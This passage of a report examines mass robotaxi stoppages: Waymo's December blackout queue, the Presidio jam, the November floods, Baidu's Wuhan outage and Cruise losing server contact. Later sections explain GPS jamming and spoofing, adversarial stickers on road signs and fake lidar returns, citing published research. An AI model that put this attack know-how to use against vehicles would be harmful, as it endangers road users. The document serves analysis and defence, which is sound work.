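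On an ordinary day this causes little delay, because the requests are spread out and the average response takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Waymo writes in its blog post that it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

In December, hundreds of robotaxis reached dark traffic lights within the same few hours, and their requests to remote staff formed a queue. Those whose requests were at the back of the queue stayed where they were, sometimes in a junction. Other drivers had to squeeze past, which slowed traffic and created more unusual situations that led to further requests. The jam also delayed the crews coming to remove the cars.

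This chain of events can happen without a faulty car. Each automated car followed a cautious rule that was reasonable for a single vehicle, but the rule failed because so many cars applied it at once. Human drivers at the same lights took more risks, but they didn't have to wait for remote staff to answer.

### A queue with invented rates

The following example uses invented request rates to show how quickly such a queue can grow. We don't have real rates because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

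Suppose 829 cars each drive for 10 minutes after receiving an answer, then send another request. Seventy agents do nothing but answer these requests. Each answer takes one minute of an agent's time, so together the agents can handle 70 requests a minute, and each car gets an answer every 829 ÷ 70 = 11.8 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, one with the agent and 0.8 in the queue. At any moment, about 129 cars are standing still.

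If each answer takes three minutes, perhaps because agents have to study dim camera pictures of a crowded junction, the same 70 agents can handle only about 23 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 35.5 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, three with an agent and about 22 waiting. At any moment, about 596 of the 829 cars are standing still.

| Agent's time per answer | Cars standing still | Average wait for an agent |
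|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39 | almost none |
| 1 minute | 129 | 51 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 479 | nearly 12 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 596 | about 22 minutes |

If N cars each drive for d minutes between requests, and c agents who are always busy take s minutes per answer, the wait is Ns/c − d − s minutes. In this example, the agents become permanently busy once an answer takes more than about 55 seconds. Cars hardly wait at all until then, but the wait grows quickly as answers get slower. Tripling the answer time from one minute to three makes the wait about 27 times as long.

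The queue would also form quickly. If all the cars were driving normally when answers began taking three minutes, more than half of the eventual 596 would be stopped within about ten minutes. If a manager took an hour to notice the problem, the queue would already be near its full size.

The company could clear the three-minute queue by putting about 191 agents on duty instead of 70, or by changing the software so that each car drives for about 33 minutes between requests instead of ten. The software change is probably easier in a sudden blackout, since a company can change a setting across its fleet faster than it can find 121 more trained people.

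The example leaves out two opposing effects. One stalled car can cause others to send requests, which would lengthen the queue. But Waymo claims that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies, which would shorten it.

The invented request rate is also probably too high. The cars in the example would send nearly 5,000 requests an hour if none had to wait, whereas Waymo's real cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals in the whole day. Seventy agents who took one minute per answer could have handled one request per crossing in 100 minutes. Unless most of the crossings came in a single burst, a simple shortage of staff doesn't fully explain what happened. Either the answers took much longer than a minute, the cars sent repeated requests, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer.

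### How many people could answer?

Waymo's figure of 70 agents dates from February 2026, two months after the blackout, and the company hasn't published how many were on duty during the blackout. The agents work as a single pool, so those on duty in December would also have been answering requests from cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles and elsewhere.

Waymo's letter suggests that even fewer agents are available for any given request, because agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. In a blackout, this team has more of its own work to do at the same time as confirmation requests increase.

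Waymo has 70 operators on duty at any one time, although KQED reports that it "employs" 70. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes almost 300 people if each works 40 hours a week, so Waymo may have trained off-duty staff it could call in, though not within ten minutes.

Waymo plans its staffing from records of past requests by city and time of day. This should work well for a busy Friday night but not for a blackout, which doesn't follow the usual pattern. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told San Francisco's elected supervisors that the company could add agents as demand rose. His colleague Sam Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added.

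Companies can shorten a queue by adding agents or by having them answer faster, but a hurried answer can be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. There is no evidence that the assistant was rushed, but the case shows that a car won't always catch a bad answer.

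### Other explanations for the stops

Shortly after the blackout, before Waymo gave its account, Smith suggested several other possible causes, including a loss of wireless communication. If Waymo's filing is accurate, this can't be the main cause, because requests were arriving and agents were answering them, though slowly. Some cars may still have had a poor connection, but neither filing discusses the network.

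Waymo wrote to Markey that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In December, the link was working but the answers were late, and some cars stayed in the junction. A car with no connection might have cleared the road sooner than one at the back of the queue for help. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Markey that its vehicles would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off a motorway, if a remote specialist failed to respond for any reason. That rule covers late answers as well as broken links, but no one has reported how well it works when a whole fleet needs help.

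Smith also considered whether the agents did reply but the cars rejected their advice. The software may find no acceptable path in a packed junction. Deputy fire chief Patrick Rabbitt told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. This supports Smith's explanation, but Rabbitt was describing Waymo stoppages in general, and Waymo hasn't said how often its cars rejected advice that evening.

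Poor management of the queue seems more likely to have made a difference. Smith had seen companies in the industry handle excess requests badly, making delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. If ten robotaxis are stuck in a line and only the first has a clear road ahead, agents who answer requests in the order they arrived may spend time on the nine cars that can't move yet. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from the blackout, and the city's count of incidents involving several vehicles supports this. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since created a triage system for these problems, which suggests that its earlier system wasn't good enough.

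### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region have more information about why the lights are off, so they can apply the four-way-stop rule more decisively and send fewer requests. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had changed how its operations team responds to power cuts and given its hotline staff more training.

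In the queue example, marking the region has the same effect as letting each car drive longer between requests, so it should work even if the number of agents stays the same. The alert may help less. If it had gone off only when requests surged at 5 pm, Waymo could have suspended service at most 55 minutes earlier than it did. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have come hours earlier, because Waymo's cars had been detecting them since noon.

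With the new system, Waymo accepts more risk at each junction in return for fewer blocked roads. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in the Chronicle article that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra human check. He may be right, since the cars evidently managed most of the crossings. But the check exists because a car can misjudge a dark junction. Waymo hasn't published how often agents told a car not to go, so we can't tell how much safety the check added.

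Marking a region can also mislead every car in it at once, if someone marks the wrong area or forgets to remove the mark when the power returns. The cars' cameras should limit the harm, because a car that sees a red light can tell that the signal is working even if the region is marked.

The changes do less for the emergency services. The city asked Waymo to connect its "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software so the cars would stay away from fires and other emergencies, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. No blackout of similar size has tested the fixes in public since then, but groups of Waymo's cars have got stuck in San Francisco at least twice more for other reasons.

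### The Presidio jam of 4 July 2026

After a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park at the southern end of the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stuck cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported around a dozen. Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove them.

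*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that witnesses saw cars stand still for up to 20 minutes and that crews needed several hours to get into the jam and clear them. Drivers got out to shout at the cars in front and found nobody inside. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, a Waymo spokesperson said that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion and that the company's roadside team had worked quickly.

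Accounts differ on how much Waymo was to blame for the jam. Lurie told the state's transportation secretary that robotaxis "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Uber also blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, but the two companies compete for passengers. More people than expected had come to the show, many in their own cars (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*), so there would have been a bad jam that night even without robotaxis.

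None of these accounts mentions dark signals or a backlog of remote requests, so the evidence doesn't show that the December fault had returned. Marking a blackout region would have made no difference. The recovery was similar on both nights. Many cars needed people to fetch them at the same time, and those people had to travel through traffic that the cars were helping to block.

The empty batteries were a new problem. Standing still probably didn't drain them by itself. A Jaguar I-PACE, the model that makes up most of Waymo's older fleet, has a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning used 3 kilowatts, three hours in a jam would take only a tenth of a full charge. The cars that ran out of charge had probably already been low after a busy day, which is a risk for any fleet whose cars are all in use during the same peak hours.

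### The floods of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, the mayor said at least five got stuck in flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one blocked traffic beside the Panhandle, a narrow city park, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused its service across the Bay Area at about 11 am.

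The car carrying Amy Gutiérrez stopped at a flooded junction, and remote staff tried for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane. The delay seems to fit Smith's suggestion about rejected advice better than a queue for help, because someone was evidently working on the car the whole time. With only about five cars stuck, there is no sign that the staff were overloaded.

The cars may have stopped at the water because of an earlier recall. In May, after one of its vehicles drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars in November as apparently "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If the cars have become more cautious, they are less likely to endanger a passenger but more likely to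 block a street. But Waymo hasn't explained the November stops, and some of the cars may have broken down in the water.

Five cars is a small number compared with the stoppages during the blackout, and the smaller fleet and early pause probably helped. Waymo went further the following week. With more storms and very high tides forecast, it talked to the mayor for several days, then paused its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, before the worst of the weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

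Keeping the cars at the depot prevents them from blocking roads but leaves passengers without a ride in bad weather. It also requires advance warning. Storm forecasts provide several days. In December, Waymo had about five hours of warning from the dark signals but didn't use it. A major earthquake could knock out traffic lights across the whole city when every car is already on the road.

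## When servers, mobile networks or satellite positioning fail

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stayed connected to the company but waited too long for answers. In Wuhan three months later, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads in one evening. The most common explanation, still unconfirmed, is that they lost their connection altogether.

### What a car can do alone

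A robotaxi carries its sensors, computers and a stored map on board, so if the mobile network fails during a trip, it can still stop for a red light, give way to a cyclist and follow the route it already has. However, it loses contact with remote staff and online services.

| What fails | What the car loses | What it still has | Which cars are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company servers | New trips, map corrections, remote assistance, monitoring | Sensors, stored map, current route | Every car that uses those servers, perhaps in several cities |
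| Mobile network | The same, and the passenger's line to customer service | The same | Cars that use that network in the affected area |
| Satellite positioning | A first estimate of position and an accurate clock | Map matching, wheel sensors, motion sensors | Cars near the interference, or all cars if the satellites fail |

A network failure can affect a whole country. In February 2024, a configuration error at the American operator AT&T cut off more than 125 million devices for at least 12 hours. A car can stop receiving messages in the same way whether a server, a phone mast or its own aerial has failed, so it can't easily detect whether other cars are affected too.

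The effect of losing a connection depends on what the vehicle uses it for. In its best practice for remote assistance, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), an industry group, expects the automated driving system to reach a minimal risk condition when it meets a situation it can't handle. A car designed this way needs the connection to get help, but not to drive. Dispatch and monitoring are less urgent still, since a car can finish a trip without a new order.

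Remote driving, by contrast, requires a working link between the car and the driver. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard for low-speed level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, includes cases where a person temporarily drives the vehicle remotely.

International rules do not yet make these distinctions clearly. According to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a United Nations text on automated driving refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one such function, remote termination. The proposal is for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention.

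A rule can also make a link necessary. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars to keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator. A company might therefore make a working connection part of the operational design domain. A car that loses its signal would then be outside its domain, even though its sensors detect the road as well as before.

### The evening of 31 March in Wuhan

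Police in Wuhan received the first reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer later put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Li and Woo's Reuters report, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A July commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a range of 80 to 100.

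The share of the Wuhan fleet that stopped is unclear. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts that fleet at more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, puts it at about 400. A hundred stopped cars would be at most a tenth of the fleet by the first estimate and about a quarter by the second. Neither figure shows how many cars were on the road that evening, so the fault may have stopped all the active cars or only some.

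Several cars stopped on fast roads. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a passenger named Lu Guanggu said that his car halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because lorries were passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

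Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, and police and an Apollo Go driver did not reach him until about 11 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Another passenger pressed the emergency button, got through within seconds and walked away from the car. When City News Service asked about the stoppage, a customer service agent claimed to know of no widespread fault, according to its report *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The agent asked for a vehicle number, which is a sensible first question when one car breaks down but not when a hundred do.

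Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported on 3 August that people could call cars again in three districts. The four-month suspension was a far longer disruption than the evening of blocked roads. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes suspensions in several other cities, some of which still had no service in late June. China also reportedly stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles.

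### What caused the Wuhan stoppage?

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" but called this finding preliminary and said the investigation was continuing. The phrase could refer to Baidu's servers, the mobile network or the cars' software.

The evidence for a network fault comes mainly from what Apollo Go told its passengers. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue", and customer service told other passengers the same. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in the connection between the cars and the company's backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. He based this on the cars stopping simultaneously, not on Baidu's records.

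An unnamed industry insider instead told the news outlet The Paper that the cars had probably met an unexpected situation and triggered a safety self-check. This fits a message on one passenger's screen about a fault in the driving system. For that same car, customer service blamed the network. Both explanations could be right, since a lost connection could cause a car to fail the self-check. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) similarly suggest that faulty cloud communication or a weakness in the algorithms activated a "safe stop".

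Two later articles are more definite but name no source for their claims. 凤凰网科技 calls the event a cloud system failure, and 数智研究社 writes that a lost link to the cloud triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place.

Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder only after the emergency call system responded, according to Wang. The car could evidently still drive, so broken sensors or brakes are an unlikely explanation. Another passenger, Zhou, told reporters that her car had warned of a problem from the start of the trip but kept going for more than ten minutes before it stopped. If a lost connection was the cause, the cars either had an intermittent signal or waited different lengths of time before stopping. An intermittent software fault would also fit both accounts.

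An official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the city would publish its findings. Five months later, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. According to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), Baidu's founder, Robin Li, claimed in November that robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers, and the company's quarterly results described an "excellent safety record". Neither statement explains the stoppage. No official cause is publicly known, and no published evidence points to an attack.

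### Cruise's lost connections

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had similar trouble in San Francisco years earlier. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of Wired's 2022 reporting, describes at least four occasions since May 2022 when Cruise's cars lost contact with the company's servers. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June. They had no safety drivers and could not move for substantial periods. Wired reported that the June stoppages were spread over about an hour and a half, and that Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes in May.

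A mobile network can disrupt automated vehicles without breaking down. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood, one day after California's Public Utilities Commission had voted to let the company expand. Cruise said that phones at a music festival across the city had overloaded the network and delayed contact between the cars and remote staff. Festivals are scheduled months ahead, so Cruise could have expected the extra phone traffic, though perhaps not its effect several miles away.

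Cruise's 2022 stoppages are the clearest public evidence that a lost server connection can stop a robotaxi fleet. Reports on them identify the server as the cause, whereas Baidu has not confirmed that a server problem was a factor in Wuhan. Cruise's software no longer matters in practice, because General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Why the cars stopped where they were

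Losing a connection stops an automated car only if a rule in its software requires it to stop. In a common arrangement, the car and the server exchange short messages at regular intervals, and the software treats the link as lost if none arrives within a set time. The rule then determines whether the car stops at once, looks for somewhere to pull over or finishes its trip.

A brief server fault can stop a whole fleet if every car has the same time limit for losing contact. Suppose a company's server restarts and sends no messages for 45 seconds. If the cars are programmed to stop after 30 seconds without a message, they all stop, but with a 60-second limit none would. A hundred human drivers with patchy phone reception would not all brake in the same half-minute, but cars running the same software might.

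Cruise's cars stood in traffic after they lost contact, so their software evidently did not require them to reach the kerb before stopping. The Wuhan cars behaved similarly, but the rule they followed can't be confirmed because no cause has been published. The insider who spoke to The Paper defended such stops and compared them with those Waymo's cars made in the San Francisco blackout, which he said were due to a mandatory local requirement. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, but that requirement does not oblige them to stop in a live lane.

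### Stop at once or drive to a safe place?

There are good reasons for a car to stop at once when it loses its connection. The car cannot identify the cause, and a failing computer or an intruder in the system would be more serious than a busy phone mast. A moving car that nobody can reach is also harder for the police or the company to control than a parked one.

Pulling over can itself do harm. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. The car misclassified the collision, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. It had not lost its connection, but the case shows that always pulling over is a dangerous rule for a car that has wrongly assessed its surroundings. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a crash.

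The case for driving on is strongest on a road like the one where Lu was stranded. If the nearest exit is two kilometres away and the car is travelling at 60 km/h, it would have to drive for two minutes without the possibility of help. If it instead stops for two hours in a lane used by 1,000 vehicles an hour, 2,000 drivers have to notice it and get round it. Driving on would be the worse choice only if those two minutes were very dangerous, and the car had already been driving itself until then.

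A car that has lost only its connection, and whose sensors still work, should probably drive on to the first place where it can stop clear of traffic. It should stop at once if it has been in a crash or if its sensors or brakes are no longer reliable. Zhu also thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over, and Waymo's stated policy for a lost connection is much the same.

China is moving in the same direction. The version of its new safety standard that officials completed in June allows remote assistance but does not let an automated driving system depend on it for driving, according to 王. If communications fail, the car must rely on its own systems. 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the final standard, in force from July 2027, specifies when level 3 and level 4 systems must start a minimal risk strategy and how they must carry it out. A Baidu subsidiary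 helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

Whether the standard would have prevented the Wuhan jams depends on where it lets a car stop, since a car that brakes on its own in the middle of an expressway has also acted without remote help. An earlier draft for level 3 cars came closer to the minimum standard that Smith wants. Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a strategy in that draft that can move the car out of the way of traffic before it stops.

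### Jamming and spoofing

A car can also lose its satellite position while its connection to its company still works. A receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small timing errors matter. The signals are also extremely weak by the time they reach the ground.

Jamming drowns out satellite positioning signals with a stronger radio signal, leaving the receiver without a position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position.

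A GPS jammer can affect people its user never thought about. In 2013, the US communications regulator proposed a fine of nearly $32,000 for a New Jersey truck driver who carried one to hide his movements from his employer. The jammer had interfered with a new landing system being tested at Newark airport. A nearby robotaxi would have been just as exposed to the interference.

How badly the car would have been affected depends on its other sensors. Without satellite fixes, errors from its wheel and motion sensors build up. If the error grows by 1% of the distance travelled, the position estimate is off by one metre after 100 metres, enough to put the car over a lane line, and by ten metres after a kilometre. Each successful match between lidar data and the stored map removes the accumulated error. In 2018, engineers at Baidu reported typical errors of 5 to 10 centimetres for a system that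 combined lidar, motion sensors and satellite positioning, which they had tested in settings that included tunnels. A tunnel cuts off satellite signals much as a jammer does, so a car that drives through one safely should also cope with brief jamming.

Lidar matching can also fail, because a long, featureless wall gives the software little to match, and snow or roadworks can make a street look different from its map. If a jammer blocked satellite signals in such a place, the car could be left with only its wheel and motion sensors and would then have to stop soon.

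### How a false position gets through

Cars usually combine their position estimates in a weighted average, in which the more certain source counts for more. If a spoofed satellite position is wrong by a distance D, the combined estimate moves by

D × L² / (L² + S²)

where L is the expected error of the lidar match and S that of the satellite position. Suppose that L is 0.1 metres, S is 1 metre and the false position is 10 metres off. The combined estimate then moves by only 10 centimetres. If poor surroundings raise L to 1 metre, the two sources count equally and the same false position moves the estimate by 5 metres. Real software also discards readings that disagree too strongly with the rest, so a crude false position may have no effect at all.

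This protection can fail. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen and colleagues tested Baidu's positioning software on recordings of six real drives, with false satellite positions added by computer. They found that combining sensors generally improves security, but their attack waited for moments when the other sources were weak. It produced an error large enough to take a car off the road at least 97% of the time, and one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane at least 91% of the time. These results are serious for the software of the time, but no real car left the road in the tests, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could keep the false signal on a moving target.

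A false satellite position can also make a car take the wrong route while it stays in its lane. In 2019, Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against spoofing, reported that it had made a Tesla Model 3 turn off a motorway too early. The car was using driver assistance, with a person at the wheel. It followed its lane by camera but relied on satellite positioning to locate its exit.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and other robots. It concludes that a false reading is dangerous only if combining it with other sensors' readings does not correct it and it then changes what the vehicle does. An attack that works on one component in a laboratory may therefore have no effect on the road. The review covers attacks on single vehicles, so it offers little guidance about whole fleets.

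Jamming can probably disrupt more cars at once than spoofing meant to steer them, because it affects every receiver within range. If a company programs its cars to stop whenever they lose their satellite position, one jammer could halt all of them in the area, while cars that can rely on map matching would mostly keep going. To steer a particular car by spoofing, an attacker must closely control the signals it receives, which is hard to do to a hundred cars at once. Nobody has publicly blamed jamming or spoofing for the stoppages in San Francisco or Wuhan.

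### When a driver's phone map fails

In 2016, phones near the Kremlin began showing their location as Vnukovo airport, nearly 30 kilometres away. This disrupted taxi apps, but drivers could still steer their taxis.

Drivers who rely on a navigation app are worse off when it fails than drivers who know the city from memory. They miss turnings, slow down to read signs and look at the phone instead of the road. If the app gives a wrong but believable direction, some will follow it, as the drivers near Denver did. But the app only tells them which way to go, so a driver who loses it can still pull over and work out the route.

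## When signs, markings and sensor signals are falsified

A false satellite signal can mislead a car about where it is. Someone can also falsify what the car's own sensors detect, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, projecting a picture onto the road or firing laser pulses at a lidar. A person looking at the same scene may notice nothing, or notice something odd and ignore it.

Researchers have fooled many single components in this way but few complete vehicles. The difference matters because a car can misread a sign and still drive safely.

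### How a small change misleads a learned model

A perception model is the part of the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects. Engineers train it to recognise a stop sign from a very large number of labelled pictures instead of writing a rule. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels. This doesn't force the model to rely on the features that people use, such as the octagonal shape and the word "STOP", so it may rely on textures or colours that a person would never notice.

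An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misread it. A toy model with invented numbers shows why slight changes can be enough. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and an ordinary photograph of a stop sign scores 1.

Random dirt that made each pixel 0.02 brighter or darker would typically change the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. But someone who knows the weights can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that every change lowers the score. The score then falls by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2, from 1 to −1. The model no longer detects a stop sign, although a person would hardly see a difference.

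Real models are far more complicated than a sum. A physical sticker also has to work from many angles and in changing light, so its changes are usually large enough for people to see. In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, small additions to a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit (Chen, Chu and colleagues, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, 2026). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a sign reader in a commercial car.

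### From one model to another

An attacker will rarely have a robotaxi company's software, but an adversarial example made with one model often fools another. Researchers call this transfer, and it probably happens because both models learned from similar pictures and rely on similar cues.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like adverts or graffiti but that sign-reading models mistake for traffic signs. They designed a false stop sign on one freely available model, printed it and filmed it outdoors. Seven models, including the original, detected a stop sign in 64% to 100% of the frames. An attack designed on one model does not always work on others, however. In computer-made test images, an older method fooled the model it was designed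 for 98.6% of the time and none of the seven others more than about 20% of the time.

Cars in a fleet that run the same software version have the same weights, so a sign that fools one will probably fool the next in similar conditions. But conditions vary. The false stop sign worked in about 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night, and a passing lorry can hide a sign from one car but not another.

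An altered sign will therefore tend to fool either nearly all of a fleet's cars or none of them. An attacker can improve the odds by first testing alterations on a similar model and discarding those that don't fool it.

### Hidden signs and false signs on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, against three published methods for hiding signs. They drove each car past altered stop and speed limit signs at 5 mph and checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display.

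Of 30 combinations of method, car and sign, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both on the same car, hid a stop sign in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The 2018 stop-sign method worked in one of its ten combinations. A sticker that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, but bad luck can't plausibly explain all 28 failures.

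Part of the explanation seems to be that the software can keep a sign in memory after detecting it. In three of the four cars, a sign detected for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car drove past the sign's position. An alteration meant to hide a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the software could detect the sign, while a false sign needs to work only once.

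Suppose the trick has probability q of working at each of these n moments. If the moments are independent, a real sign stays hidden with probability qⁿ, while a false sign gets into memory with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 moments, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign from the car on only 12% of approaches. A false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment gets into memory on 88% of approaches. Successive camera frames are similar, so the moments aren't independent and the true gap is smaller, but inserting a false sign is still easier than hiding a real one.

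This probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Ma and colleagues, who tested false signs on two production cars. In 97% of runs, the display showed a false speed limit of 5 km/h or a false warning about children. The newer method may also be better, and two cars are a small sample.

Both experiments scored what appeared on a display, so neither shows how the cars would have driven. Ma and colleagues tested driving behavior in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten trials, while pictures made with earlier methods never did. One of the older pictures fooled the software only at close range, too late to affect whether the car stopped.

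Real cars have occasionally acted on falsified road markings and signs. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put small stickers on a road surface and made a Tesla steer towards the opposite lane. The following year, the security company McAfee slightly altered a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla began to accelerate towards 85 mph. Both cars were using driver assistance with a person at the wheel, and neither had a robotaxi's lidar or detailed map.

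### From false laser returns to hard braking

A robotaxi's software can reject a false detection at several stages before it affects the driving. In their 2025 review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues trace a false vehicle through these stages. An attacker creates it by firing laser pulses at the car's lidar, timed to imitate reflections from a vehicle ahead. The table adds a further stage, map comparison, which matters more for false signs than for false vehicles.

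| Stage | What can reject the false detection | How it can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Pulse timing that varies unpredictably, so imitations don't match | An older lidar with regular timing |
| Object detection | Too few points, or the wrong shape | Points arranged to suit the model's weaknesses |
| Sensor fusion | Cameras and radar detect nothing there | Software that gives the lidar more weight |
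| Tracking | The object vanishes after a frame or two | An object that lasts long enough to start a track |
| Map comparison | A sign that is not on the map, or an object off the road | An object that no map contains, such as another car |
| Prediction | The object seems unlikely to cross the car's path | A false movement towards the car's lane |
| Planning | The object is too far away to require a reaction | A predicted collision, which leads to hard braking |

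The early stages of processing stop crude attempts. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes tests in which fake lidar returns sent at various angles and in various patterns produced no false obstacle in Baidu's Apollo software. A real vehicle reflects many more points over a wider angle. Attackers have since learned to fool detection models with fewer points, but imitating an object less than five metres away remains difficult because a real one would fill much of the lidar's view.

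This protects the car because an object usually has to be close before it causes hard braking. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could get round this by faking a moving vehicle at medium range. Tracking software is built to tolerate a few missed detections, so once it has accepted the false vehicle, it fills the gaps in an unsteady imitation and makes it more convincing. Prediction software may then extend the false vehicle's path into the car's own lane. The researchers consider this attack feasible with existing techniques, but they present an analysis, not a road test.

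In a related test on recordings of real traffic, switching a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracking software discard the vehicle's history. The new track was too short for the software to predict the real vehicle's path.

Sensor fusion should defeat many attacks on a single sensor, but researchers have seldom checked. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review had been tested against it. High success rates on a single camera model are therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a robotaxi with cameras, lidar and radar, though the lack of tests doesn't show that the robotaxi is safe. Fusion also involves a trade-off. A vehicle that brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle will rarely hit a real one, but a single false reading can stop it. If it waits for two sensors to agree, it is less likely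 to brake for a false obstacle but may fail to brake for a pedestrian whom only the lidar has detected.

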